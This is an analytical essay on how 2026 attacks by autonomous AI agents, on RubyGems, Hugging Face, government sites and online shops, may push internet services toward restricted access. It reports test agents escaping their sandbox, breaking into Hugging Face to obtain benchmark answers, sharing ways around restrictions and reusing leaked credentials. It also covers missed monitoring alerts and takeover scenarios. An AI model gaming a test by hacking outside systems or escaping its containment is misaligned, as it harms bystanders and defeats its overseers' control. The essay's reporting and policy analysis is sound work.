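# Will attacks by autonomous AI agents push the internet toward closed access, and at what cost?

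## What open access is and who can restrict it

Open access to an internet service means that a stranger can use it without first getting approval, proving who they are or paying. (The phrase also names a separate movement in academic publishing.) Much of the internet works this way. Anyone with a browser can read an encyclopedia article, and anyone with an email address can open an account on most code-sharing sites. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web in 1989, held that any program should be able to fetch any page without negotiating access first, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026). The US digital-rights group EFF (2026) points out that automated reading lets the Internet Archive preserve old copies of websites, journalists investigate discrimination and shoppers compare prices.

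In 2026, AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction, attacked several open services. These included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and, according to some researchers, RubyGems, a public library of program code. The operator of such a service can respond by fixing the weakness the attackers used or by letting fewer strangers in. If many operators restrict access, the internet becomes more closed, and some of the harm falls on people who attacked nobody.

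### Five freedoms

Open access bundles together five things a stranger may be free to do:

1. read pages, in person or through a program
2. open an account
3. publish or upload something for others to use
4. run code on someone else's computers, for instance on a cloud company's free plan
5. download source code, or the weights of an AI model

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run the model on their own computers.

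An operator can restrict one of these freedoms without restricting the others. RubyGems is a package registry, a public library of shared code that programmers can download. PyPI is the equivalent for Python, and npm for JavaScript. When attackers flooded RubyGems with junk packages in May 2026, its maintainers switched off new registrations. Downloads continued, as did uploads by existing users, SecurityWeek reported, so most Ruby programmers would have noticed nothing. But newcomers hoping to publish their first package that week could neither register nor publish, since publishing requires an account.

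### Bots, crawlers and agents

A bot is any program that visits a service automatically. A crawler is a bot that fetches web pages, usually by following links from one to the next. Search engines depend on crawlers to build their indexes. A crawler that copies what it finds for reuse elsewhere is a scraper.

Since 1994 website owners have used a file called robots.txt to list the parts of a site they would like crawlers to avoid. Compliance is voluntary. The current standard, *RFC 9309* from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), says crawlers are "requested to honor" the file's rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". The file also identifies crawlers by name, so an owner who wants to exclude a particular one needs to know its name. In September 2026 Amazon wanted to keep out Muse, a personal agent from Meta. Muse had no crawler name to put in the file, so Amazon relied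 on its conditions of use instead, according to Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*.

Engineers have not settled how the word "agent" relates to "bot". The charter of the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* working group, which is designing a way for bots to prove their identity, counts AI agents as bots. *Web bot auth Glossary* (Meunier, 2025), a draft written for the same group, instead treats a bot as one type of agent. What happens when the program meets an obstacle matters more than its label.

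A scripted bot follows fixed instructions. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) calls such bots "(relatively) dumb, deterministic programs that perform a single, simple function". If a site refuses a scripted bot, the bot stops or repeats the same request until its programmer rewrites it. An agent can treat the refusal as another problem to solve. It can switch from a bare request to an ordinary browser, work inside a session where its user has already logged in, or pass a CAPTCHA (a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs) to a solving service. Some agents also avoid the mouse and scrolling patterns that gave earlier bots away. *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) observes that agents increasingly navigate complex digital environments in ways their operators never scripted step by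 step.

This difference is easy to overstate, because people have always rewritten their spamming and scraping scripts to get around defences. Agents remove the wait for a programmer and much of the programmer's wage. The same flexibility also makes agents useful, since an assistant that gave up at the first broken link would be little use for booking a train. Pattison and colleagues cite the difference to argue for more access. They argue that rules written against scrapers should not automatically apply to an agent that does only what its user is entitled to do.

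### Who controls what

In principle, website owners control who can read their sites. They can publish a robots.txt file, put pages behind a login or refuse requests outright. Their options for controlling agents are crude. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) describes two: blocking all automated access, or building an authentication system, which takes a good deal of engineering. A large retailer can afford to build one, but a small organization such as a village history society probably can't.

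In practice many site owners share the decision about whom to let in with a content delivery network, a company that keeps copies of a site's pages on servers in many cities. It answers each visitor from a nearby server, which makes pages load faster and helps the site survive a surge of traffic. Visitors' requests reach the network before they reach the site, so the network can also turn them away. One such company, Cloudflare, manages 30% or more of the 10,000 most popular sites, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making.

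Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested pages from the 10,000 most popular sites twice, once as an ordinary Chrome browser and once as ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI's software uses when it fetches a page for someone. The requests were otherwise identical. The agent got the same page as the browser on 74% of sites, an altered page on 5%, and a refusal on 21%. Only 5.7% of sites refused an unknown bot with no AI name. A few intermediaries accounted for most of the refusals of AI agents, and 88% of those refusals did not match a rule in the site's robots.txt. Some owners presumably chose to refuse agents, while others may never have looked at the setting, and researchers cannot tell which from outside.

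Package registries control three of the freedoms for the code they hold: opening an account, publishing and downloading. They are often small organisations that serve very many people. Volunteers have done most of the work of running RubyGems.org for most of its existence, according to LWN, a news site about free software. Registries also depend on bigger companies. The RubyGems status page lists Amazon's cloud service and the delivery network Fastly among its suppliers. Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* (2026) reports that the maintainers turned to Fastly for extra firewall protection during the May attack. A volunteer registry's options for handling a suspicious visitor therefore depend partly on what its supplier sells or donates.

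Cloud companies decide who may run code on their machines, and in some ways they have become more open. Computerworld (2026) reported that by May 2026 Cloudflare was letting agents open an account, start a paid subscription, register a web address and put code online, provided that a human had first accepted the terms of service. The same company had begun blocking AI crawlers by default the year before. It can make business sense to restrict what one kind of program may do while letting a different kind do other things, which is a good reason to distrust any single measure of how open the internet is.

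AI laboratories decide who may use the models that run on their own computers and whether to release a model's weights. They can change who has access at any time, and they can withhold the weights of future models. But they cannot take back weights they have already released, because copies spread as soon as people download them, and anyone with a copy can remove the model's safeguards fairly easily. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the most capable ones.

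### Restrictions, from mild to severe

A restriction is any condition that an operator puts on access. The rate limit, a cap on how much one visitor may do in a given time, is the mildest in common use. A forum thread, *Update failing due to rate limiting by RubyGems*, gives the registry's caps as 10 requests a second to its website and 100 sign-up or login requests in ten minutes. Anyone who exceeds a cap gets an error message, usually for a few minutes. People browsing by hand never come near these caps, so the people who notice them run automated systems, like the site administrator in that thread whose software update failed.

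Some sites go a step further and delay visitors with a holding page, which makes the visitor's computer do a small calculation before the real page appears. A reader waits a moment, or longer on an old phone, while a crawler fetching a million pages has to do the calculation a million times.

Charging for access excludes developers who can't afford the fee. Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, admits only agents whose operators pay for its data licensing programme, according to *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)* (Neely, 2026), a summary of reporting by the Verge. Large AI companies can afford this, but a student who has built an agent over a weekend cannot.

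An identity check asks visitors, who may be people or programs, to prove who they are. Chen and colleagues took pages that had refused their self-declared agent and requested them again through a real AI company's fetcher, which works from an internet address that the company has published as its own. The fetcher received 77% of them. The 21% figure therefore overstates how often sites refuse agents that can prove their identity, and some of those refusals were sensible because the visitor could not prove it was who it claimed to be. Such checks burden honest programs whose makers have no recognised address.

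Approval adds a decision by somebody else. On Arch Linux's *gitlab*, where volunteers develop a version of the Linux operating system, administrators closed registration after a wave of spam and asked newcomers to email them for an account. The newcomer has to write an email and wait for a volunteer to read it, and a shy beginner may not send one. Cloudflare runs a far larger approval scheme for bots. According to Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, a critical commentary, a bot's maker has to apply to get on Cloudflare's list of trusted bots, meet its policy and generate enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes bots that become inactive. The traffic requirement can be hard for new or small bots to meet.

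The most restrictive policy is default deny, which refuses every visitor or program that nobody has approved in advance. In the best-known case, Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers since July 2025 unless the site's owner allows them. Default deny blocks even people the operator has never heard of, and they often have no obvious place to complain.

The order is only rough. A week's wait may bother people more than a fee of a few cents, and an identity check that takes most people a minute shuts out anyone without the right documents.

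### Putting the question in a testable form

Whether agent attacks will close the internet is too broad a question for evidence to settle, but it becomes manageable if we ask which freedom each restriction reduces, for whom, for how long, and whether an agent attack caused it. RubyGems stopped newcomers from opening accounts from 12 May until 16 May, when it reopened registration, according to a copy of its notices at IsDown (2026). Yelp restricts reading through an agent for people whose agents have not paid, with no end date in sight. Yelp's motive looks commercial, so its restriction would be poor evidence that attacks are reducing access.

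The fourth question is the hardest because operators have many other reasons to restrict access: copyright disputes with AI companies, advertising revenue lost when an AI answer replaces a visit, the server costs of heavy crawling, and laws requiring sites to check visitors' ages.

Many publishers had used robots.txt to turn AI crawlers away well before the 2026 attacks, as Zhao and Berman document in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025). Reddit blocked the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine in 2025 over AI companies' use of Reddit's content, and news outlets were doing the same by April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). By September 2025, Techdirt's *We’re Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* (2025) was complaining that veteran campaigners for an open internet were cheering the closure on. Because this trend was already under way, a new restriction in late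 2026 is little evidence by itself that agent attacks are closing the internet. It counts as an effect of the attacks only if there is reason to think it would not have happened otherwise, for example because it followed a break-in at that service and closed the route the attackers had used.

Operators' own explanations are of limited help in identifying why they restrict access. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab cited security when they blocked agents from customer accounts in 2026, but the agents were working for the banks' own customers. Neely suggests that a business might also block agents because it doesn't want an intermediary between it and its buyers, and the same bank could have both motives.

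Operators sometimes cannot tell what attacked them. Gridinsoft's *RubyGems May Attack* reports that researchers attribute the May attack on RubyGems to agents run by OpenAI, while RubyGems says it cannot confirm this from its own evidence. The maintainers had closed registration because of a flood of junk packages, months before anyone raised that attribution with them. They would presumably have done the same if people had sent the packages.

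## The agent attacks of 2026 and how the attacked platforms responded

Of the services that AI agents are known to have attacked in 2026, only RubyGems reported blocking new users in response, and it lifted the block after four days. Hugging Face suffered a much deeper break-in, repaired its systems and announced no new limits on its users. Most of the other victims have said little publicly about what they changed. This sample is small and covers only a few months, and it would miss any service that restricted access without announcing it.

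The attacks had two origins. In some, agents that an AI company was training or testing attacked outside services because that helped with a task, though nobody had told them to attack anyone. In others, criminals chose the targets and sent agents to break in. An AI company can stop the first kind by shutting down its own test, but it can't shut down an open-weight model that a criminal runs on his own computers.

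### RubyGems

*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) reconstructs the May attack from the packages the agents left in the public registry. The earliest package dates from 5 May. The agents submitted more than 2,000 packages on 11 and 12 May, and RubyGems closed registration on 12 May. The next day, RubyGems reported that the flood of packages had stopped, and that it had blocked the accounts responsible and removed more than 500 malicious packages.

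For months nobody could work out the attack's purpose. Kovacs reports in *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* that Maciej Mensfeld of the RubyGems security team worried that the flood was hiding something more sophisticated, though he had no proof. The security company Socket opened some of the packages and found calendars and meeting agendas from three London councils. Much of this material appeared to be public already, which made theft an odd explanation. Socket's guesses included spam, a scraper using the registry as free storage, and a test of how easily someone could abuse a registry.

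Kitts and colleagues think the agents were doing web-lookup tasks and used RubyGems to fetch pages indirectly. According to Gridinsoft's summary, the agents did this through a second site, RubyDoc.info, which builds documentation for Ruby packages. An agent published a package containing a small program. RubyDoc.info ran the program while processing the package, the program fetched the council pages, and the results went back to RubyGems inside another package. The agents also needed many accounts, and they got past the email confirmation that RubyGems requires of new users.

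So the agents exploited strangers' freedom to open accounts, to publish and to run code on someone else's computers.

The agents also tried to exploit a fault in how RubyGems' delivery network stored certain sign-in responses, which could expose one user's key to another. This was more dangerous than the junk, because anyone with such a key might have been able to publish a new version of somebody else's package, which other programmers would then have installed. Kitts and colleagues don't know whether the agents obtained any keys this way. Ruby Central, the organisation behind RubyGems.org, said in September that its investigation found no evidence that they did.

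RubyGems repaired this fault on 9 July and cancelled the older keys it affected. Kitts and colleagues say that the discovery and repair were independent of their investigation. The fault that could have done the most damage therefore stayed open for almost two months after registration had reopened. The four-day closure gave the maintainers time to clean up but did not fix it.

Closing registration didn't keep the agents off RubyGems for long. RubyGems had planned to use the time to add firewall protection and tighten the limit on how fast anyone could create accounts, according to the notices copied in IsDown's *Outage in RubyGems* (2026). When it reopened registration on 16 May, it didn't say whether both changes were in place. The agents published five more packages on 26 and 27 May and another 83 on 18 June. That is far fewer than the earlier 2,000 in two days, perhaps because of tighter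 limits or because the later agents had smaller jobs to do. There is no report that RubyGems closed registration again.

The evidence that these were OpenAI's agents is strong, though circumstantial. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, but anyone could have chosen those names. The better evidence is that the agents behaved like those that had taken over a German wiki in the same month. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) quotes the investigators' finding that the RubyGems agents were after 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. Both groups also used the same outside tool to read web pages. OpenAI has confirmed that the wiki agents were its own, according to Willison (2026) in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. An imitator in June would have had to copy the habits of agents that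 the investigators did not write about until September. OpenAI replied to the RubyGems findings that the tasks were benign, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*. That may well have been true, but the maintainers still spent days cleaning up after the agents.

According to the investigators, OpenAI had not told RubyGems about its part in the attack before their report came out. Willison thinks that either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own records, even after the Hugging Face break-in, or it knew and said nothing, and he considers both bad. Without that information, the maintainers could not ask the company responsible to stop when the attack happened in May, so they were left with measures that limited access for every newcomer.

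### The German wiki and the government websites

The wiki was DseWiki, a German forum that visitors could edit. The agents there were working on a timed task that involved looking things up on the web. They used the wiki to ask one another for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions, according to The Hacker News. The first attempt to edit a public wiki that Kitts and colleagues saw was on 11 May, the day the flood at RubyGems began.

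Nobody has reported how DseWiki's operator responded. Willison describes the wikis the agents used as disused, so perhaps nobody was around to respond. Many other sites stay open because their owners have lost interest. Those owners are unlikely to close them because of attacks, though a hosting company might eventually take them offline.

In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Tried to Hack US and Canadian Government Sites* that agents had also tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government websites. The attempts arose from automated searches for public data. This looks like the RubyGems pattern again, in which an agent turns to hacking to get a document that anyone may read. Reuters has reported that agents inadvertently released by major AI companies broke into some other government sites.

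None of these governments is reported to have restricted access afterwards. A government site that exists to publish records would lose much of its purpose if it blocked unknown visitors, and the agents were looking for the kind of material it publishes. Making the records easier to download might do more to prevent such attacks than restricting access would, at least where the agents have no other goal.

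### Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a much larger target. People use it to share AI models, datasets and small applications called Spaces. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, a replay of the attack, shows that agents carried out 17,613 recorded actions while breaking into the platform between 9 and 13 July 2026. The pace was uneven, with 7,677 actions on 11 July and 1,135 the day before, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

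The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had lost control of a test of how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company ran two models in an isolated environment, with some of their usual safeguards switched off so that it could see their full abilities. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release.

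The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved. Some of those 198 may be impossible. Agents stuck on a task began looking for the answer elsewhere. They left one another notes in an internal store of software packages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198 unsolved ones. They then used a weakness in the store to reach the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and attacked it to get them.

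The agents got in by uploading a dataset built to exploit weaknesses in Hugging Face's software. The company's servers process uploaded datasets automatically, and processing this one first exposed internal credentials and later let the agents run commands. They ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets. In under 13 hours, they went from one machine to administrator-level control of several groups of machines. They copied four private code repositories and some private data. They also altered a private code repository and proposed merging the change, but nobody did, and it never reached the live service.

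The harm could have been far worse, because many people download and run models from Hugging Face, and an attacker who tampered with a popular one could have reached all of its users. Hugging Face saw no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, lists what the company changed. It closed the weaknesses in its dataset processing, rebuilt the machines the agents had taken over, and replaced the stolen credentials. It set up faster alerts, so that a serious warning reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week. It also introduced "stricter admission controls", which sounds like a restriction on visitors but concerns what may run on the company's own machines. (Its staff had to investigate with an open-weight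 model, because commercial ones refused to handle the attack data.)

The list includes no new limit on who may register, upload or download. Hugging Face recommended that users replace their access tokens and check their accounts for odd activity, which takes a few minutes. The agents got in through a dataset from a stranger, and Hugging Face chose to fix the software that reads datasets rather than accept them only from people it had approved.

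Hugging Face probably reacted so differently from RubyGems partly because it faced a different type of attack. Hugging Face had found the faults that let the agents in, and once it had fixed them it could keep accepting datasets. RubyGems was flooded with junk packages, each uploaded in the ordinary way, so no single fix would have stopped them. Money and staff may have mattered too. Hugging Face is a company with a security team and outside investigators to call on, while RubyGems has relied heavily on volunteers.

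### Credentials that an identity check would have accepted

The agents could act on Hugging Face through real users' accounts instead of fake identities. On 10 July, one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could upload material, and posted the credentials where other agents could use them.

If Hugging Face had required a passport to open an account, the owners of those 14 credentials could have passed the check and still left their tokens in public, and the agents would have entered as verified users. A check every time someone uses a token would be harder to get around, but people create tokens so that their programs can run unattended, and an unattended program could not pass a passport check.

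Identity checks would have been a bigger obstacle at RubyGems, where the agents had to create accounts in bulk. Software can easily get past hundreds of email confirmations, but producing hundreds of convincing identity documents is much harder. Such checks would help less against attackers who can use existing accounts.

Agents had been using other people's Hugging Face accounts for two months before the company noticed the July intrusion. OpenAI's investigation found that an agent had used an exposed Hugging Face token on 13 May to look for a file it needed. On 26 May agents found six more tokens, and one agent used a token to build a small relay for web traffic inside a Space. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July break-in.

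Agents also used two other services in July. One, which OpenAI calls only Organization 1, stores software files for its users. Agents used an exposed credential to store stolen data and tools in one user's account, and OpenAI found no sign of harm beyond that account. The other was the cloud company Modal, where a customer had put an application online that required no login. An agent broke into the application and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. A login might well have kept the agents out of that application, which slightly supports the case for restriction. But the restriction would have applied to only one application, and Modal had no need to close anything to the public.

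### What OpenAI shut down

The most drastic restrictions after the Hugging Face attack were those OpenAI placed on its own agents. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off outbound network access for the research environment involved. By 23 July it had shut down all work using the family of research models responsible, except for one little-used version that it found and stopped on 29 July. It stopped training the main model on 25 July.

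OpenAI had missed several chances to act sooner. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and investigators traced the activity to agents that were using the package store as a noticeboard. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the store offline. OpenAI removed some of the agents' access, told the software's maker about one of the weaknesses and resumed security testing on 7 July. The next day, agents were on the internet again.

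Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On 19 July there was an alert that seemed unrelated, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents might be responsible. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

These delays suggest that operators can't count on AI companies to warn them in time, and that the companies have plenty of room to improve their own safeguards. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. OpenAI made this measurement itself, on a test it designed after the incident. Still, if a handful of laboratories contain their test agents properly, this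 type of accident should become rarer without any website having to restrict access. It probably won't disappear, since the laboratories will keep training more capable models and presumably keep making mistakes.

### The criminal campaign

Containing test agents does not stop people who attack on purpose. In October, Reuters revealed the year's best-documented criminal campaign in an investigation that Claims Journal reprinted as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026).

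Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, had been looking for copies of Cairn, an open-source system for running teams of AI agents. Its author says it was not designed for hacking. Fagerland found about two dozen copies that hackers were using and had accidentally left open to the internet, so he could watch them work.

The busiest attacker was a Chinese speaker who began on 25 September, giving the agents instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. By mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites, mainly online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. They had got into sites belonging to more than 100 companies. A successful break-in usually took about 23 hours, nearly all of it without human help. The agents appeared to run on both Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

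Fagerland put the cost of using the models at about $5,000, or $50 per success and about $4 per site tried. The estimate leaves out the hacker's time and equipment, and it doesn't cover earnings. Reuters could not establish how much data the agents took, if any. But a skilled person who spent 23 hours on each victim would cost far more than $50 per victim and could not work around the clock.

In one case, the agents found no flaws in a large company's main application. They then searched public records for other systems connected to the company and found a publicly accessible control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they had exploited it to run their commands. The company could restrict access to such a panel without its customers noticing. Much ordinary security work consists of finding restrictions like this that don't inconvenience honest visitors.

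The victims' responses were brief. The farm-equipment maker Deere told Reuters that it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The appliance company SharkNinja said that the agents had entered a separate site with product support information, and that it had contained the threat. Cummins, which makes engines, was investigating a report about a website that an outside supplier ran for it. None of the three announced that it would shut visitors out. Requiring strangers to get approval before visiting would soon drive customers away, so such companies have a strong reason to look for another remedy.

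Other criminals carried out similar attacks. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, documented break-ins at seven organisations by Russian-speaking extortionists who used the AI coding tool Cursor. In September it described a separate series of attacks on 25 companies, in which at least 600,000 credit card records were stolen. Nobody knows what share of all such campaigns researchers have found. Fagerland could see only the hackers who had left their systems exposed, and more careful hackers may also be more skilled.

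### The responses so far

In its report on the July break-in, OpenAI predicts that criminals will refine the methods its test agents used and use them against targets they choose. It calls such attacks a credible near-term threat to companies and expects them to be more sophisticated than the one on Hugging Face.

If that happens, an operator who repairs one fault at a time may face agents that find the next one sooner. Operators can also use AI agents to look for faults, as OpenAI recommends, and Hugging Face has already used AI to detect its intruders and reconstruct what they did. The 2026 cases are too few to show whether AI helps attackers or operators more.

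The table lists what each victim is known to have done. "None reported" means no public account describes a restriction, but the victim may have added one without announcing it.

| Case | Origin | Restriction on users | Duration | Repair or other response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May 2026 | AI company's agents, according to investigators | No new accounts; tighter sign-up limits planned | About four days (12–16 May); unknown for the limits | Removed packages and blocked accounts in May; fixed the key fault in July |
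| DseWiki, May 2026 | AI company's agents | None reported | – | None reported |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | AI company's agents | None reported | – | Closed the faults, rebuilt machines, replaced credentials, improved alerts |
| US and Canadian government sites, reported October 2026 | Agents searching for public data | None reported | – | None reported; the attempts failed |
| Deere, SharkNinja and Cummins, autumn 2026 | Crime | None reported | – | Deere took remedial action, SharkNinja contained the threat, Cummins was investigating |

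## The case for restricting access

The case for restricting access rests on harm to bystanders. If a service lets strangers upload files, open accounts or run programs unchecked, some of them will use it to attack somebody else. The operator avoids the work of checking, and the damage falls on other people. The main proposals would leave most of the web open to readers and add checks at particular points, above all where people rent computing power.

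### How an open service passes costs to others

The argument starts with the claim that AI makes sophisticated hacking cheaper and more widely available. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies made this claim in an open letter in August 2026, warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The criminal campaign that autumn, which cost about $50 per successful break-in, fits the warning well.

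Agents are also persistent, whereas a person who has spent three days on one server will usually give up and try an easier one. Gold and Lyngaas report that experts warn a single agent could look for weaknesses faster and more persistently than hundreds of human hackers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, the founder of a security company says that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, can link several weaknesses together and then stay hidden indefinitely if it needs to. Open services used to have some protection because few visitors had both the skill and the time to abuse them.

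An open service can give an attacking AI agent a way in and a base for attacks on others. The agents that broke into Hugging Face got in by uploading a dataset and used an unprotected application at another company, Modal, as a base. Free computing is usually too limited to run a capable AI model, but it is enough to relay traffic, which hides where an attack comes from.

The victims may have no connection with the service. Botnets, networks of hijacked devices that an attacker controls remotely, have worked like this for years. In March 2026 the United States, Germany and Canada acted against four botnets that had infected more than 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers, according to 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese explainer. The operators rented the devices to other criminals, and the devices took part in hundreds of thousands of attacks while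 their owners paid for the electricity. A hijacked camera still works, so its owner has little reason to notice the problem or pay to fix it.

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. The textbook example is a factory that pollutes too much because it doesn't pay for the harm its smoke causes. By the same logic, an operator that bears none of the cost of attacks on other people will do too little checking.

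I find no fault with the logic, but it applies to some services much better than others.

The externality argument fits a relay or an unguarded application, whose operator may never suffer the damage. It fits RubyGems and Hugging Face less well, because they were victims themselves and had plenty of reason to protect their systems. Openness also benefits outsiders who pay nothing, such as the companies that build on free Ruby code. So an externality alone doesn't show that a given service is too open. That depends on how much harm the checks would prevent and how many honest users they would turn away.

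### Amodei's warning and the worst case

Much of the urgency comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He fears that a stronger version of the Hugging Face swarm could use a lasting botnet to seize control of the whole internet by September 2027, perhaps as early as that March, at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and roughly 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026).

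Security specialists disagree about how much damage AI agents could do. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel, who thinks swarms of agents could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify says that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, that the best current models need massive data centres, so an escaped model would have few places to run.

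Thickstun's doubt is a decent argument for checking cloud customers. If a swarm needs scarce, expensive computers, whoever rents them out can switch it off. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that AI companies can monitor and cut off attackers who use commercial models, and that attackers who use open-weight models still have to pay for computing. He called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". But somebody has to notice the swarm before they can stop it. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, told Ortutay that an agent might rent computing from an outside company that had no idea what it was hosting.

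In the worst case researchers have described, a "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without human oversight, while finding its own money and computing power and avoiding shutdown. If its makers lost control, copies could spread across several countries and cloud companies, and removing them all would be very hard. Such agents would appear between 2028 and 2030, according to a simple extrapolation that assumes the relevant abilities double every seven or eight months. Faster progress would bring them sooner. The researchers think early versions would be unlikely to escape control, and they consider self-sustaining agents a more speculative threat than deliberate use of such agents by criminals or states.

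They want stronger identity checks on customers who buy computing power and better defences for hospitals and utilities, but they doubt that any one measure would be reliable. Cloud checks would do least against states, which are likely to be among the first users, because a government with its own data centres doesn't need a cloud account.

Amodei wants AI companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities, and has promised outside safety evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. His warning supports the claim that time is short, but it doesn't make him an advocate of default deny.

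Critics also see a commercial motive. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls the talk of slowing the frontier a moat, meaning a barrier against competitors. Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, takes cheap AI hacking seriously but fears that a handful of companies will use it to lock everyone else out of the technology. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would probably gain from rules that made open-weight models harder to run. This doesn't show that Amodei is wrong, but it is a reason to give more weight to people like Lee, who reach part of the same conclusion while rejecting the idea that the danger is unlimited.

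### Checking who rents computers

Banks have to check who their customers are before handling their money. Know-your-customer rules for cloud computing would require companies that rent out computing power to make similar checks.

At present, even the large cloud companies mostly check that a customer can pay. They ask for a working card or bank account, and may ask a business for a tax number or registration details. These details help them bill the customer but are much less useful for identifying who is using the rented machine, particularly if the card is stolen.

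In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed going further. Sidley's *New Know-Your-Customer and Reporting Rules Proposed for Cloud Providers* (2024) reports that the government based its case on harm to third parties, because foreign hackers had used American cloud services to steal data, spy and attack critical infrastructure. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, had a second aim. According to BTW Media's *New U.S. regulations on cloud enterprises*, she pointed out that the United States controlled exports of advanced chips, but foreigners could use the same chips remotely in American data centres.

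*BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024) explains that under this proposal, each cloud company would have to write an identification programme suited to its own risks, with procedures for collecting information from current and prospective customers and verifying their identities. The company would then report on its foreign customers to the Commerce Department, and separately report certain transactions in which foreigners might train powerful AI models. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would also have duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024). Although the government was interested in foreigners, a company would have to ask all its customers for some information to find out which ones were foreign.

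Slack, Duffy and colleagues note in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the proposal also extended well beyond rented servers. Its definition of cloud services included content delivery networks, proxies (which relay traffic) and the services that translate web addresses into the numerical addresses computers use. A delivery network's customers are mainly website owners, so people reading a page would not have to prove their identity, but someone abroad setting up a small website might.

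The proposal does not seem to have become law. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's collection of AI laws and policies, still listed it as unfinished in March 2025. In December 2026 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was still asking the government to require such screening, which suggests that no general rule was in force.

On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a narrower interim final rule to stop people getting round export controls by remotely using advanced chips in third-country data centres, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *Trump administration issues end-user ID rule for overseas data centers*, a summary by the news aggregator V³ Aware, says the rule requires some overseas data centres to identify their end users. The rule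 is meant to keep American computing power from rival states, and it does not cover a criminal who rents an ordinary server in Ohio.

Smith's proposal is also aimed at rival states. He wants cloud companies to screen customers who develop AI on their machines and to report suspicious behaviour, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). He presents the checks as an extra layer of protection around open-weight models. Microsoft has a financial interest in this, because it rents computers to people who run those models and would keep their business if screening persuaded lawmakers to tolerate them. It can presumably also afford a compliance department more easily than a small hosting company can.

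### Checking programs and publishers

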